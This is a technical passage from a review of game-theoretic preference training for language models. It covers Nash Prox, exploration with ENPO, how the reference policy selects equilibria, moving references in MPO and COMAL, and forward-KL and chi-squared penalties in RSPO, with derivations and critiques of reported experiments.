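Combining the two results gives convergence for any $\tau$ up to 1, with no lower limit. The number of comparisons grows at the same order as before, but that order omits constants that may be huge. In a game like rock-paper-scissors at $\tau = 0.1$, raising the total strength to 13 means the bound guarantees a tenfold reduction in the divergence only after about 600 rounds. At $\tau = 0.05$, the last term is $800\varepsilon$, so the subgames also need accurate solutions. The proof therefore removes a restriction on the game but does not give a practical training schedule.

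### Nash Prox

The practical version, *Nash Prox*, replaces the separate rounds with a continuously moving target policy $\pi_{\text{target}}$. It minimises the average of

$$\left(\ell(y) - \ell(y') - \frac{p-1/2}{\tau+\tau'}\right)^2,$$

where

$$\ell(y) = \frac{\tau}{\tau+\tau'}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} + \frac{\tau'}{\tau+\tau'}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{target}}(y)}.$$

With $\tau' = 0$ this is online IPO. After each gradient step, the target's parameters move a fraction $\kappa$ of the way toward those of the trained policy, so one round corresponds to roughly $1/\kappa$ steps. Tiapkin and colleagues found that lowering $\kappa$ during training helped. With the schedule $\kappa_t = 1/(0.3t+1)$, the target copies the policy almost completely at first, but after 100 steps it moves only about 3% of the way per step.

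The convergence theorem does not cover this version. It assumes clipped gradients, growing batches and subgames solved to a given accuracy, whereas Nash Prox changes each subgame before solving it. A moving average of parameters also differs from a moving average of log-probabilities.

### Experiments

In a synthetic experiment, Tiapkin and colleagues trained a neural policy that receives a random matrix as its prompt and chooses from a finite list of actions. The matrix determines the preferences, which in general fit no Bradley-Terry model, and exploitability can be computed. Nash Prox with $\tau' = 10\tau$ reached lower average exploitability over 25 random seeds than online IPO, Nash-MD, extragradient (EGPO) and online direct preference optimisation (DPO). Online DPO, which assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, diverged. Exploitability fluctuated for every method except Nash Prox.

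These curves are good evidence that the second penalty stabilises training, but poor evidence about the threshold, although the paper treats them as proof that the condition is necessary. Nash Prox almost certainly violated the condition too. Its total penalty was $11\tau$, so with even 1,000 network parameters, $\tau$ would have had to exceed about 128 to meet the condition, and the policy could then have learned almost nothing.

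For the language model experiment, the same team first fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on example answers, then trained small adapters on top of it with each method. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model judged the comparisons during training, and a separate 27-billion-parameter one judged the final models on new prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won, with 99.9% confidence intervals:

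| | against the fine-tuned model | against online DPO | against online IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **online IPO** | 93.6 ± 1.1 | 47.2 ± 1.7 | – |
| **online DPO** | 93.3 ± 1.1 | – | 52.8 ± 1.7 |
| **Nash Prox** | 94.3 ± 1.0 | 53.4 ± 1.7 | 56.3 ± 1.7 |

Nash Prox's lead over online IPO is the most informative result, because the second penalty is the main difference between the two methods. The intervals are about as wide as one would expect from several thousand comparisons alone, so they probably don't include variation between training runs.

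The results provide little evidence about cyclic preferences. Online DPO beat online IPO here, although it diverged in the synthetic game and is not designed to find an equilibrium. The win rates among the three trained models also fit a single scale of quality almost perfectly. Given Nash Prox's win rate against online DPO and online DPO's win rate against online IPO, a Bradley-Terry model predicts that Nash Prox beats online IPO in 56.2% of comparisons, and the measured figure is 56.3%. Preferences between individual responses could still form cycles that average out when whole models are compared.

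Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of their language model comparison because they estimated that each configuration would take on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours. Nash-MD has to sample from a geometric blend of two models, and the available EGPO code repeatedly unloads and reloads the optimiser. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Nash Prox beats the methods with the strongest theoretical support.

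Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO on Gemma-2-2B and report that it beat their baselines after the same number of training epochs, judged by the ground-truth preference that defines the game. But EGPO's two-step update did not stabilise a neural policy in the synthetic test, so its advantage remains uncertain. Both Gemma tests and the 2023 summarisation test of Nash-MD give only win rates against a few other models, which do not measure exploitability.

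### When the important responses never appear

Methods that sample from the current policy can also be slow to find a preferred response that the policy rarely gives, and no penalty toward a recent policy can solve this. Suppose nine people in ten prefer response 1 to response 2, $\tau = 0.02$, and the reference gives response 1 about once in 22,000 samples. The penalised equilibrium gives response 1 almost every time, because the preference adds 20 to its log-odds and the reference subtracts only 10. But until response 1 is sampled, every comparison is between two copies of response 2 and the gradient is zero. With a separate logit for each response, the first useful comparison comes after about 11,000 pairs on average.

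Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that this waiting time can grow exponentially in $1/\tau$ for INPO, which also samples from the current policy. They construct a game in which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the duality gap stays above a constant through round $T$ whenever

$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\,e^{1/(4\tau)},$$

where $n$ is the batch size. At $\tau = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, INPO can fail until $n(T+1)$ exceeds about 900 million. At $\tau = 0.02$ the figure is about 3,400, and at $\tau = 0.05$ it is below 2, so the result matters only for weak penalties.

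This is consistent with INPO's convergence theorem, which assumes that each update is accurate even for responses the policy almost never gives. The constructed game is also a worst case. A network might learn to prefer a rare kind of answer from comparisons between more common answers that resemble it.

The remedy proposed by Nan and colleagues, *Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization* (ENPO), trains a second, exploratory policy to look for opponents in parts of the game that the data cover poorly. ENPO pairs each of the exploratory policy's responses with one from an earlier policy, estimates how often each of the two beats the current policy, and fits the next mirror descent step to these estimates. An extra term in the loss rewards the policy for keeping its own recent responses likely, so that exploration does not destabilise training. With these changes, the number of samples that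 the guarantee requires no longer grows exponentially in $1/\tau$.

ENPO's guarantee assumes a finite set of candidate policies that contains nearly all the exact mirror descent updates. For language models, the team replaced the search for an exploring opponent with an approximation that needs less computation, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They report consistent gains over RLHF and preference-game baselines on several benchmarks, using the same amount of compute. These gains alone do not show that the exploring policy found rare responses that ordinary sampling would have missed.

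## Choosing the reference policy and deciding whether to move it

The reference policy is part of the game, so two developers with the same judge and penalty strength but different references can end up with very different models. In the earlier example with two responses, where nine people in ten prefer response 1 and $\tau = 0.1$, the equilibrium probability of response 1 is about 0.36 if the reference gives it one time in a hundred, and about 0.00005 if the reference gives it one time in a million.

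A weaker penalty can compensate, but the developer has to know to use one. With the second reference, response 1 becomes the more likely one only when $\tau$ is below 0.029, compared with 0.087 for the first.

### How a change in the reference moves the equilibrium

Suppose $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the penalised equilibria for two references, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, with the same preferences and the same $\tau$. Write the equilibrium formula for each in logarithms, subtract one from the other, and take the inner product with $\pi_2 - \pi_1$. The win rates cancel, as they did in the argument about errors in the preference model, and $\tau$ cancels too:

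$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2,\pi_1) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \left\langle \pi_2-\pi_1,\; \log\mu_2-\log\mu_1 \right\rangle.$$

Bounding both sides as in that argument gives

$$\|\pi_2-\pi_1\|_1 \le \max_y \left|\log\frac{\mu_2(y)}{\mu_1(y)}\right|.$$

If no reference probability changes by more than about 10%, at most five percentage points of equilibrium probability shift between responses. A weaker penalty does not tighten this bound, as the case of two responses shows. The equilibrium log-odds are then the reference log-odds plus a term for the preference, and lowering $\tau$ enlarges the preference term but leaves the reference log-odds unchanged.

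The bound becomes useless when a reference probability is close to zero. Two policies can never differ by more than 2 in total, so the bound rules nothing out once some reference probability changes by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Changing a probability from one in a hundred to one in a million gives a bound of 9.2. Changing it from one in a million to zero gives an infinite bound, and here the equilibrium can change completely. At $\tau = 0.02$, a reference that gives response 1 with probability one in a million leads to a policy that gives it more than 99% of the time, while a reference that never gives it leads to a policy that never gives it either. Noticing any difference between these two references would take about a million samples.

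Long responses cause the same trouble. If two reference models differ by 0.05 in log-probability per token, always in the same direction, their log-probabilities for a 200-token response differ by 10. Comparing how often each model gives each kind of answer is more informative. When the judge treats all answers of a kind alike, the bound also holds for the total probabilities of the kinds.

### Which original equilibrium the reference selects

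When the original game has many equilibria, the reference settles which of them the penalised equilibrium approaches as $\tau$ shrinks.

Let $\pi_\tau$ be the penalised equilibrium and $\pi^\circ$ any original equilibrium. In the original game $\pi^\circ$ wins at least half the time against $\pi_\tau$, and the earlier bound on a rival's advantage limits how much more it can win:

$$\frac12 \le P(\pi^\circ \succ \pi_\tau) \le \frac12 + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ,\mu) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau,\mu).$$

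Hence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau,\mu) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ,\mu)$, so the penalised equilibrium is at least as close to the reference as every original equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors with the rock-heavy reference and $\tau = 0.1$, the divergence is about 0.051 for the penalised equilibrium and 0.057 for the original one.

As $\tau$ goes to zero, so does the exploitability of $\pi_\tau$ in the original game, provided that rival policies also stay within the support of $\mu$. Any limit of $\pi_\tau$ is therefore an equilibrium of the original game, and no other equilibrium is closer to the reference. Only one equilibrium can be closest, because any mixture of two equilibrium policies is also an equilibrium policy and the divergence is strictly convex. It is the *information projection* of the reference onto the set of equilibria.

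Suppose rock in rock-paper-scissors comes in two wordings, and the reference uses the first three times as often as the second. Both wordings have the same win rate against any opponent, so the equilibrium formula keeps the ratio at three to one for every $\tau$. A language model makes many such choices between phrasings that the judge rates equally, and preference training leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the reference. This holds only if the judge is almost exactly indifferent. If the two wordings are the only possible responses, a 51% preference for one adds 1 to its log-odds at $\tau = 0.01$, which multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

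### An experiment in steering toward a chosen equilibrium

*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026), a single-author preprint from September, tests whether a developer could use this selection on purpose. The experiments use small games with exact payoffs and involve no language models or sampled comparisons. In each of the five main games, a single number identifies each equilibrium in the family under study. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, that number is how often the first player bluffs with a jack, and every value from 0 to 1/3 belongs to an equilibrium.

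Leal chose nine target equilibria in each of five games and used each target as the reference, with $\tau = 0.5$ and 20 random seeds. When the reference stayed fixed, training ended 0.002 from the target on average. When training periodically reset the reference to the current policy, the average error was 0.007, and the median exploitability, which here adds both players' gains, was 0.00005. With resets, four games had average errors below 0.006, and the fifth had an average error of 0.029.

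The result for fixed references mostly tests the solver, because a reference that is already an equilibrium is its own penalised equilibrium. Any departure from it incurs a penalty without improving the payoff. It was less obvious that the target would stay the same through the resets, or that the starting policy would not matter. To check the latter, Leal started Kuhn poker runs at a bluffing rate of 0.05 with the reference at 0.30, and at 0.30 with the reference at 0.05. In both cases the policy ended at the reference.

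References that are not equilibria are a better test of the theory. Leal made 75 such references by mixing equilibrium policies with uniform play, and compared the endpoint of training under each reference with that reference's information projection. Regressing the measured values on the predicted ones gave a slope of 0.969 (95% confidence interval 0.950 to 0.987), and the average error was 0.012. The projection is therefore a good approximation of the endpoint, though not exact at a finite penalty strength.

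Policies trained with these fixed references remained exploitable by 0.08 to 0.25. Leal attributes this to fixing a reference that is not an equilibrium, but the amount also depends on $\tau$. In Kuhn poker, reducing $\tau$ from 2 to 0.35 lowered exploitability from 0.25 to 0.085, and in theory it should keep falling toward zero as $\tau$ decreases. At $\tau = 0.25$, however, training became unstable and exploitability rose to 0.195. The step size was probably too large for the weaker penalty, in which case smaller steps would have let exploitability keep falling.

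Some runs appeared to have converged but had settled in the wrong place. In one game, the default step size produced policies with a median exploitability of only 0.0007, but their position along the family of equilibria had a standard deviation of about 0.10 across seeds. In an earlier version of the study, a single run of this kind had landed near the predicted equilibrium by luck. Training longer with a quarter of the default step size removed almost all of the variation.

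A second failure persisted with the smaller steps. In the game with the largest average error, a target of 0.32 led to a policy at about 0.186. With exploitability below $10^{-8}$, this policy is an equilibrium, but a different one from the target. An exact solver would never have left the target, so the error must come from the approximate solver. The first resets may have moved the reference before the policy had reached it.

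The recipe is hard to transfer to language models because it needs a reference that is already an equilibrium, and a developer who had one could deploy it without further training. Results with rougher references are less predictable. In Kuhn poker, with a reference that only leaned toward cautious actions, the predicted bluffing rate was 0.029, but training with resets ended at 0.115.

### Uniform, supervised and data-generating references

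A uniform reference is the simplest choice for theory. The divergence from it is a constant minus the policy's entropy, so the penalty selects the original equilibrium with the highest entropy. For text, this reference fails at ordinary values of the penalty strength $\tau$. If strings have 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and fluent text has about seven equally likely continuations at each token, the log-odds of fluent text under the uniform reference are about $-1{,}775$. If the judge always prefers fluent text to gibberish and is otherwise indifferent, the preference adds only $0.5/\tau$ to these log-odds. The equilibrium would consist almost entirely of gibberish unless $\tau$ were below about 0.0003.

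The supervised fine-tuned model avoids this, because it already writes fluently and developers can test its safety before preference training begins. It also provides sensible defaults where the judge has no preference between responses. But it may rarely produce some good responses, and the penalty then keeps them rare.

A third candidate is the policy that generated the responses in the preference data. It is the natural choice if the penalty is meant to keep the trained model where the preference model is accurate, because the earlier limit on log-ratios then restricts how far the equilibrium policy can move from the data-generating policy. However, that limit is loose at ordinary penalty strengths. It also covers only the equilibrium policy's responses, while the earlier offline guarantee requires the data to cover every rival policy's responses too.

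The supervised model often generated the data, in which case the last two candidates are the same. When they differ, the two reasons for the penalty support different references, because safety is a reason to choose whichever model the developer has tested. Public datasets may also contain answers from many models, some of them weak, and a reference that imitates the whole dataset pulls the trained model toward the weak answers too.

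### References that miss good responses

*Distillation* trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and it tends to drop rare kinds of output. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, asked whether a developer should distil before or after preference training. If distillation comes first, preference training uses the small model as both its starting point and its reference. Otherwise it uses the undistilled model, which retains more of the rare kinds of output, for both.

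Their first experiment replaces text with points in a plane. The true distribution has eight clusters, the fuller reference has six, and the distilled reference has four or three. The reward is highest at the centre of one chosen cluster. Cha and Cho trained with several standard algorithms, a range of penalty strengths and 20 seeds per setting. In almost every setting, distilling last gave a higher reward, with less variation between seeds, and extra training did not close the gap. Even before training, the fuller reference produced more than twice as many points in the region of highest reward as the three-cluster distilled reference did.

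A reference that almost never gives a good response does damage because training rarely samples that response and because the penalty limits how common it can become. Their explanation is instead that the penalty on the response becomes enormous and that in DPO the gradient vanishes. Neither happens at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference and every log-ratio is zero. The penalty becomes large only after the policy has made the response much more common than it was at the start.

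Cha and Cho also ran a language model test with three seeds, using SmolLM2 models with 360 million parameters for the fuller reference and 135 million for the distilled one. Distilling last again gave higher reward, but this is weak evidence about missing responses. The models differed in size during preference training, so the larger one may have learned better because of its size. Also, the reward measured how likely a text was under a third model, which they had distilled from the 360-million-parameter model at a low sampling temperature. Such a model favors the responses its teacher already produces most often, so the test hardly involved rare responses.

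All these experiments optimise one policy against a reward rather than in a game. But the reference enters both equilibrium formulas in the same way, so the concern applies to preference games too.

### Combining several references

A developer who worries about gaps in one reference might use several. One way is to penalise the policy for its divergence from each reference $\mu_i$, with weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that this is the same as using one combined reference:

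$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu_i) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu_\alpha) - \log\sum_y \prod_i \mu_i(y)^{\alpha_i}, \qquad \mu_\alpha(y) \propto \prod_i \mu_i(y)^{\alpha_i}.$$

The last term of the first equation does not depend on $\pi$, so it cannot affect the choice of policy. The paper works with rewards, but the identity does not involve them, so it also holds in the preference game. If both players have the same references and weights, the constants cancel from the payoff.

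The combined reference $\mu_\alpha$ is a geometric average, so if one model never gives a response, neither does $\mu_\alpha$, however often the others give it. An ordinary mixture picks model $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$ for each response, so it gives every response at least $\alpha_i$ times as often as model $i$ does. The same paper describes an earlier approximation by Le and colleagues that amounts to a harmonic average. It reduces the probability of responses that one model rarely gives even more than the geometric average does.

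The following calculation combines the two references from the start of the section with equal weights, again with $a = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.1$:

| reference | probability of response 1 under it | equilibrium probability |
|---|---|---|
| first model alone | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| second model alone | 0.000001 | 0.00005 |
| ordinary mixture | 0.005 | 0.22 |
| weighted sum of KL penalties | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
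| harmonic approximation | 0.000002 | 0.0001 |

Summing the KL penalties toward several references makes sense when low probability under any one of them should be enough to rule out a bad response. Mixing the models' probabilities is better for recovering good responses to which one model gives little probability.

### Moving the reference after each round

A developer can replace the reference during training instead of looking for a better fixed one. Each round solves the penalised game with the same $\tau$ and makes the solution the reference for the next round. Pérolat and colleagues used this idea in *regularised Nash dynamics*, the learning rule behind DeepNash, a program that reached master level at the board game Stratego. The underlying proximal point method for optimisation dates from the 1970s.

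Write $\pi_k$ for the reference in round $k$ and $\pi_{k+1}$ for the penalised equilibrium that the round produces. By the equilibrium formula, $\log \pi_{k+1}(y)/\pi_k(y)$ equals $P(y \succ \pi_{k+1})/\tau$ minus a constant. Average this once over responses from any policy $u$ and once over responses from $\pi_{k+1}$, then subtract:

$$\mathrm{KL}(u,\pi_k) - \mathrm{KL}(u,\pi_{k+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1},\pi_k) + \frac{P(u \succ \pi_{k+1}) - 1/2}{\tau}.$$

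If $u$ is an original equilibrium, it wins at least half the time, so the last term is nonnegative. Each round therefore brings the policy closer to every original equilibrium, by at least as much as the policy moved. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) proves this inequality and bases its method on it. The inequality holds for any $\tau$, so the penalty need not weaken over time.

The distance to an equilibrium cannot fall below zero, so the moves must shrink toward zero. A policy that stops moving must be a penalised best reply to itself with itself as the reference, so every response it gives must have a win rate of 1/2 against it. If it gives every possible response some probability, it is an equilibrium of the original game, but if it has dropped some responses, one of those might still beat it. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, a policy that always plays rock would never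 move, even though paper beats it.

To exclude this, Liu and colleagues assume that some original equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. This assumption is as demanding as the similar one for optimistic updates, and it fails if the starting model even occasionally writes gibberish, although they call it mild and much weaker than the bounded log-ratios that other papers assume. Wang and colleagues state a similar convergence theorem for *magnetic preference optimisation* (MPO) that requires only a starting reference with full support.

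The average policy has a guarantee that does not depend on either result. Summing the identity over $K$ rounds shows that no rival $u$ has an advantage of more than $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u,\mu)/K$ over the average policy, where $\mu$ is the starting reference. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million under $\mu$ and $\tau = 0.1$, 14 rounds are enough to bring exploitability below 0.1.

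Near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each exactly solved round at $\tau = 0.1$ multiplies the deviation from it by about 0.33, so two rounds shrink the deviation almost tenfold. At $\tau = 1$ the factor is 0.96, and the same reduction takes about 58 rounds.

Implementations solve each round only approximately. Liu and colleagues prove that convergence still holds if the divergence between the exact and approximate solutions of round $t$ is at most $c^2/(9t^4)$, where $c$ depends on the starting model and the equilibrium. This constant can be so small that, for rock-paper-scissors with a uniform starting reference, the proof requires a first-round divergence of at most about $2 \times 10^{-16}$. Mirror descent with a separate logit for each response can reach such accuracy because it converges linearly, but training a neural network cannot.

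### Results for MPO and COMAL

Wang and colleagues reset the reference after a preset number of iterations because it is hard to tell when a round has reached its equilibrium. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on prompts about safety. The cost scores in the table come from a separate model that rates how harmful a response is, and lower scores are safer. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the supervised model, with ties counted separately.

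| | cost, PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | cost, HH-Harmless prompts | preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| supervised model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
| after round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% |
| after round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% |
| after round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% |
| without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% |

Each round used new prompts, so the gains between rounds reflect both a new reference and more training. The run without self-play used as many prompts as all three rounds together but did only about as well as one round on the cost scores, which suggests that the resets mattered. A separate comparison with a fixed reference also favoured the moving one. The gains in general abilities were small. After four rounds, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0.

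Unlike the theory, the implementation of MPO uses the same frozen copy of the model as both the reference and the opponent, to save memory. A round that runs to its end then produces the penalised best reply to the frozen copy, which is exactly one step of plain self-play with step size $1/\tau$. Plain self-play spirals away from the equilibrium when preferences are cyclic, so the convergence theorem does not cover MPO in this form. This may not have affected the experiments, because they ran for only three or four rounds and safety judgements may contain few cycles.

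COMAL keeps the current policy as the opponent. Liu and colleagues first tested it on three responses whose preferences form a cycle, with majorities of 90%, 90% and 80%. The original game's only equilibrium is $(4/11, 3/11, 4/11)$. COMAL reached it, INPO with a fixed reference converged to a different policy, and iterative DPO kept switching between policies that almost always give a single response.

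For the language model test, they trained Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 iterations, or seven passes over the prompts. COMAL was identical to INPO with weak regularisation for two passes and then reset its reference. It kept improving until the sixth pass, whereas the other methods had begun to decline by then. The best COMAL model won the following shares of comparisons with the best models from other methods:

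| opponent | COMAL's win rate |
|---|---|
| supervised model | 74.5% |
| DPO | 70.6% |
| iterative IPO | 55.9% |
| INPO, stronger regularisation | 55.2% |
| INPO, weaker regularisation | 51.3% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that every win rate is strictly above 50%. The last one corresponds to 413 wins on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, and chance alone would put evenly matched policies within 3.5 points of 50% in 95% of such tests. The same model judged both training and evaluation, so the comparison at least measures success in the game used for training. It does not isolate the effect of the reset, because COMAL also used a KL penalty per step five times as large from the reset onward.

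The settings were also far from what the theory covers. The reported values imply $\tau \approx 0.0007$ and a step size of 500 in the first two passes, about 375,000 times the largest step that the COMAL paper's theorem allows for solving a round. As with ONPO, the experiment suggests that the method works well as a training recipe but does not show whether training approached an equilibrium.

### What a moving reference gives up

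With a fixed reference, the equilibrium's divergence from the starting model is at most $1/(2\tau)$. With a moving one, that limit applies to each round separately, and nothing pulls the policy back to where it began. Adding up the log-ratios over $K$ rounds gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_K(y)}{\mu(y)} = \frac{K}{\tau} \times (\text{average win rate of } y \text{ over the rounds}) - \text{constant}.$$

This is the equilibrium formula with a penalty strength of $\tau/K$, except that the win rates are averages over successive opponents. With two responses, the two formulas match exactly. In the example where the reference gives response 1 a probability of one in a million, the policy gives it probabilities of about 0.00005, 0.003, 0.14 and 0.90 after the first four rounds. Ten rounds at $\tau = 0.1$ restrain the policy about as much as a fixed reference at $\tau = 0.01$.

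That helps if the rare response really is better, but hurts if the preference model overrates it. Moving far from the starting model weakens both reasons for the penalty. Stopping after a few rounds limits the harm, and the number of rounds then becomes another way to adjust the penalty's strength.

The starting model does keep some influence over which equilibrium the process reaches. Under the full-support assumption, every original equilibrium $u$ wins exactly half the time against every policy, so the last term of the identity for one round vanishes. Summing over all rounds gives

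$$\mathrm{KL}(u,\mu) = \mathrm{KL}(u,\pi_\infty) + \sum_{k} \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1},\pi_k),$$

where $\pi_\infty$ is the limit. The sum is the same for every $u$, so the equilibrium closest to the starting reference is $\pi_\infty$ itself. If rock has two wordings in a three-to-one ratio, they keep that ratio through every reset.

Approximate solutions weaken this influence. Leal started Kuhn poker runs from references at 0.03 and 0.30, both equilibria, and reset the reference every 10 iterations. The runs ended at 0.069 and 0.318, although exact solutions would not have moved. Most of the distance between the two references remained, but a much larger model trained on noisy comparisons could drift further. A developer who wants both the stability of a moving reference and a permanent tie to the starting model can keep the original penalty and add a second one whose reference moves, as Nash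 Prox does. The result is then the equilibrium of the penalised game.

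## Replacing or supplementing the KL penalty

The forward KL and the chi-squared divergence are two common alternatives to the KL penalty for measuring distance from the reference. Like the KL penalty, they have no upper limit, so switching to either would not help a developer who wants a bounded penalty. They grow large for different policies, though, and lead to very different equilibria.

### Where each divergence grows

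The usual penalty is the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu)$. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\pi)$, averages $\log \mu(y)/\pi(y)$ over the reference's responses. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio of the probabilities without a logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi,\mu) = \frac12\sum_y \mu(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}-1\right)^2 = \frac12\left(\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\mu(y)}-1\right).$$

The factor of 1/2 follows Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. With two responses, the three divergences take these values:

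| probability of one response | reverse KL | forward KL | chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi$ gives 0.1, $\mu$ gives 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 4.9 |
| $\pi$ gives 0.1, $\mu$ gives one in a million | 1.06 | 0.11 | 5,000 |
| $\pi$ gives 0.001, $\mu$ gives 0.9 | 2.29 | 5.89 | 4.49 |
| $\pi$ gives one in a billion, $\mu$ gives 0.9 | 2.30 | 18.3 | 4.50 |

When the policy favours a response that the reference almost never gives, the reverse KL grows slowly and the chi-squared divergence grows very fast. The forward KL hardly changes in that case, but it grows without limit when the policy drops a response that the reference often gives.

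Chi-squared therefore makes sampled gradients even less stable. It multiplies a response's gradient by $\tau\,\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, whereas the reverse KL multiplies it by $\tau\log\pi(y)/\mu(y)$. For the earlier 400-token response with a log-ratio of 200, at $\tau = 0.05$, the multiplier is about $4\times10^{85}$ under chi-squared and 10 under the reverse KL.

### What each penalty does to the equilibrium

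Both alternatives are strictly convex if the reference has full support, so the penalised game still has exactly one equilibrium. Solving for the best reply gives a limit on each:

- Under chi-squared, no response can be more than $1+1/\tau$ times as likely as under the reference.
- Under the forward KL, no response can be less than $1/(1+1/\tau)$ times as likely as under the reference.

At $\tau = 0.1$, chi-squared lets the policy multiply a response's reference probability by at most 11, and the forward KL lets it multiply that probability by no less than 1/11. The corresponding limits under the reverse KL are about 22,000 and 1/148. Chi-squared has no lower limit, so the policy can drop a response entirely, and the forward KL has no upper limit.

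In the running example, nine people in ten prefer response 1 and $\tau = 0.1$. The equilibrium gives response 1 with these probabilities:

| penalty | reference gives it 1% of the time | reference gives it one time in a million |
|---|---|---|
| reverse KL | 0.36 | 0.00005 |
| forward KL | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| chi-squared | 0.05 | 0.000005 |

Under the forward KL, the rarity of response 1 in the reference makes almost no difference. This helps when the reference gives a good response very little probability, but it makes it just as easy for the policy to favor a bad response that the preference model overrates. The chi-squared penalty is the most conservative. With the second reference, it makes response 1 the more likely response only if $\tau$ is below about $8\times10^{-7}$, compared with 0.029 for the reverse KL.

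### Adding a penalty to self-play

RSPO, the method of Tang and colleagues, lets a developer swap one penalty for another without changing the rest of training. It adds a penalty $R$ to the loss of SPPO, the unpenalised self-play method described earlier:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\left(P(y\succ\pi_t)-\frac12\right)\right]^2 + \lambda R(\pi,\mu).$$

The squared term fits the new policy to a mirror descent step. Training draws samples only from the current policy, so it avoids Nash-MD's blend of the current and reference policies, which suits only the reverse KL. Near the current policy, the gradient of the squared term is $-2\eta$ times the gradient of the win rate, so the penalty strength of the game is $\tau = \lambda/(2\eta)$, not the weight $\lambda$ itself.

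The convergence theorem requires that, for any two policies $\pi$ and $\hat\pi$,

$$\left\langle \nabla R(\pi)-\nabla R(\hat\pi),\;\pi-\hat\pi\right\rangle \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\hat\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi,\pi).$$

The left side measures how strongly the penalty pulls the two policies together. For the reverse KL the two sides are equal, by the calculation that explained why the penalty turns cycling into convergence. For the forward KL the left side is

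$$\sum_y \frac{\mu(y)\left(\pi(y)-\hat\pi(y)\right)^2}{\pi(y)\,\hat\pi(y)},$$

which is never negative but can be too small. With $\mu = (0.999, 0.001)$, $\pi = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $\hat\pi = (0.8, 0.2)$, it is 0.014, and the condition requires 0.081.

A mix of $a$ times the reverse KL and $b$ times the forward KL avoids this problem. The reverse KL contributes $a$ times the required amount, and the forward KL cannot reduce that. If $a$ is below 1, the theorem applies as it would to a penalty $a$ times as strong.

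Chi-squared does not meet the condition, although Tang and colleagues state that it does. For chi-squared, the left side of the condition is $\sum_y(\pi(y)-\hat\pi(y))^2/\mu(y)$. When $\mu$ and $\pi$ are both $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $\hat\pi = (0.01, 0.99)$, this is 0.96, which is below the required 2.25. Training with chi-squared may still converge, since the penalised game remains strongly monotone, but this theorem does not prove it. The proof would hold if some reverse KL were added.

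### What the penalties changed in RSPO's experiments

Tang and colleagues trained three models for three rounds on about 60,000 prompts. The judge was PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Win rates are length-adjusted percentages, and lengths are in characters. Self-BLEU measures how much responses to the same prompt overlap, so lower values mean more variety.

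| penalty | Mistral win rate | Mistral Self-BLEU | Llama win rate | Llama length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (SPPO) | 28.5 | 0.758 | 38.8 | 2,066 |
| forward KL | – | – | 36.6 | 1,948 |
| reverse KL | 34.2 | 0.691 | 43.7 | 2,504 |
| forward and reverse KL | 35.4 | 0.714 | 41.8 | 2,465 |
| chi-squared | 30.0 | 0.739 | – | – |

The reverse KL accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the forward KL raised the win rate by 1.2 points on Mistral and lowered it by 1.8 on Llama. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is up to about 1.7 points, so these results do not show that combining the two is better than using the reverse KL alone. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the reverse KL raised the win rate only from 50.5% to 51.8%. Tang and colleagues also chose the penalty and its weight separately for each model, which favours the penalised runs.

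The forward KL made responses shorter. On Mistral, raising its weight in the mix from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the average length from 2,411 to 2,286 characters. This is probably because minimising the forward KL amounts to supervised training on the reference's responses, and the reference, the original Mistral model, averages only 1,676 characters. Stronger reverse KL and chi-squared penalties made Mistral's responses longer, which is puzzling because they also pull the policy toward the reference.

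Stronger forward KL penalties also lowered Mistral's raw win rate. Tang and colleagues attribute this to forward KL failing the convergence condition, but the chi-squared penalty fails the same condition and did not lower the win rate.

Variety is greater under the reverse KL, probably because the penalised equilibrium preserves the reference's variety among responses that the judge rates equally. This may seem surprising, since the reverse KL has a reputation for concentrating a policy on a few kinds of response.

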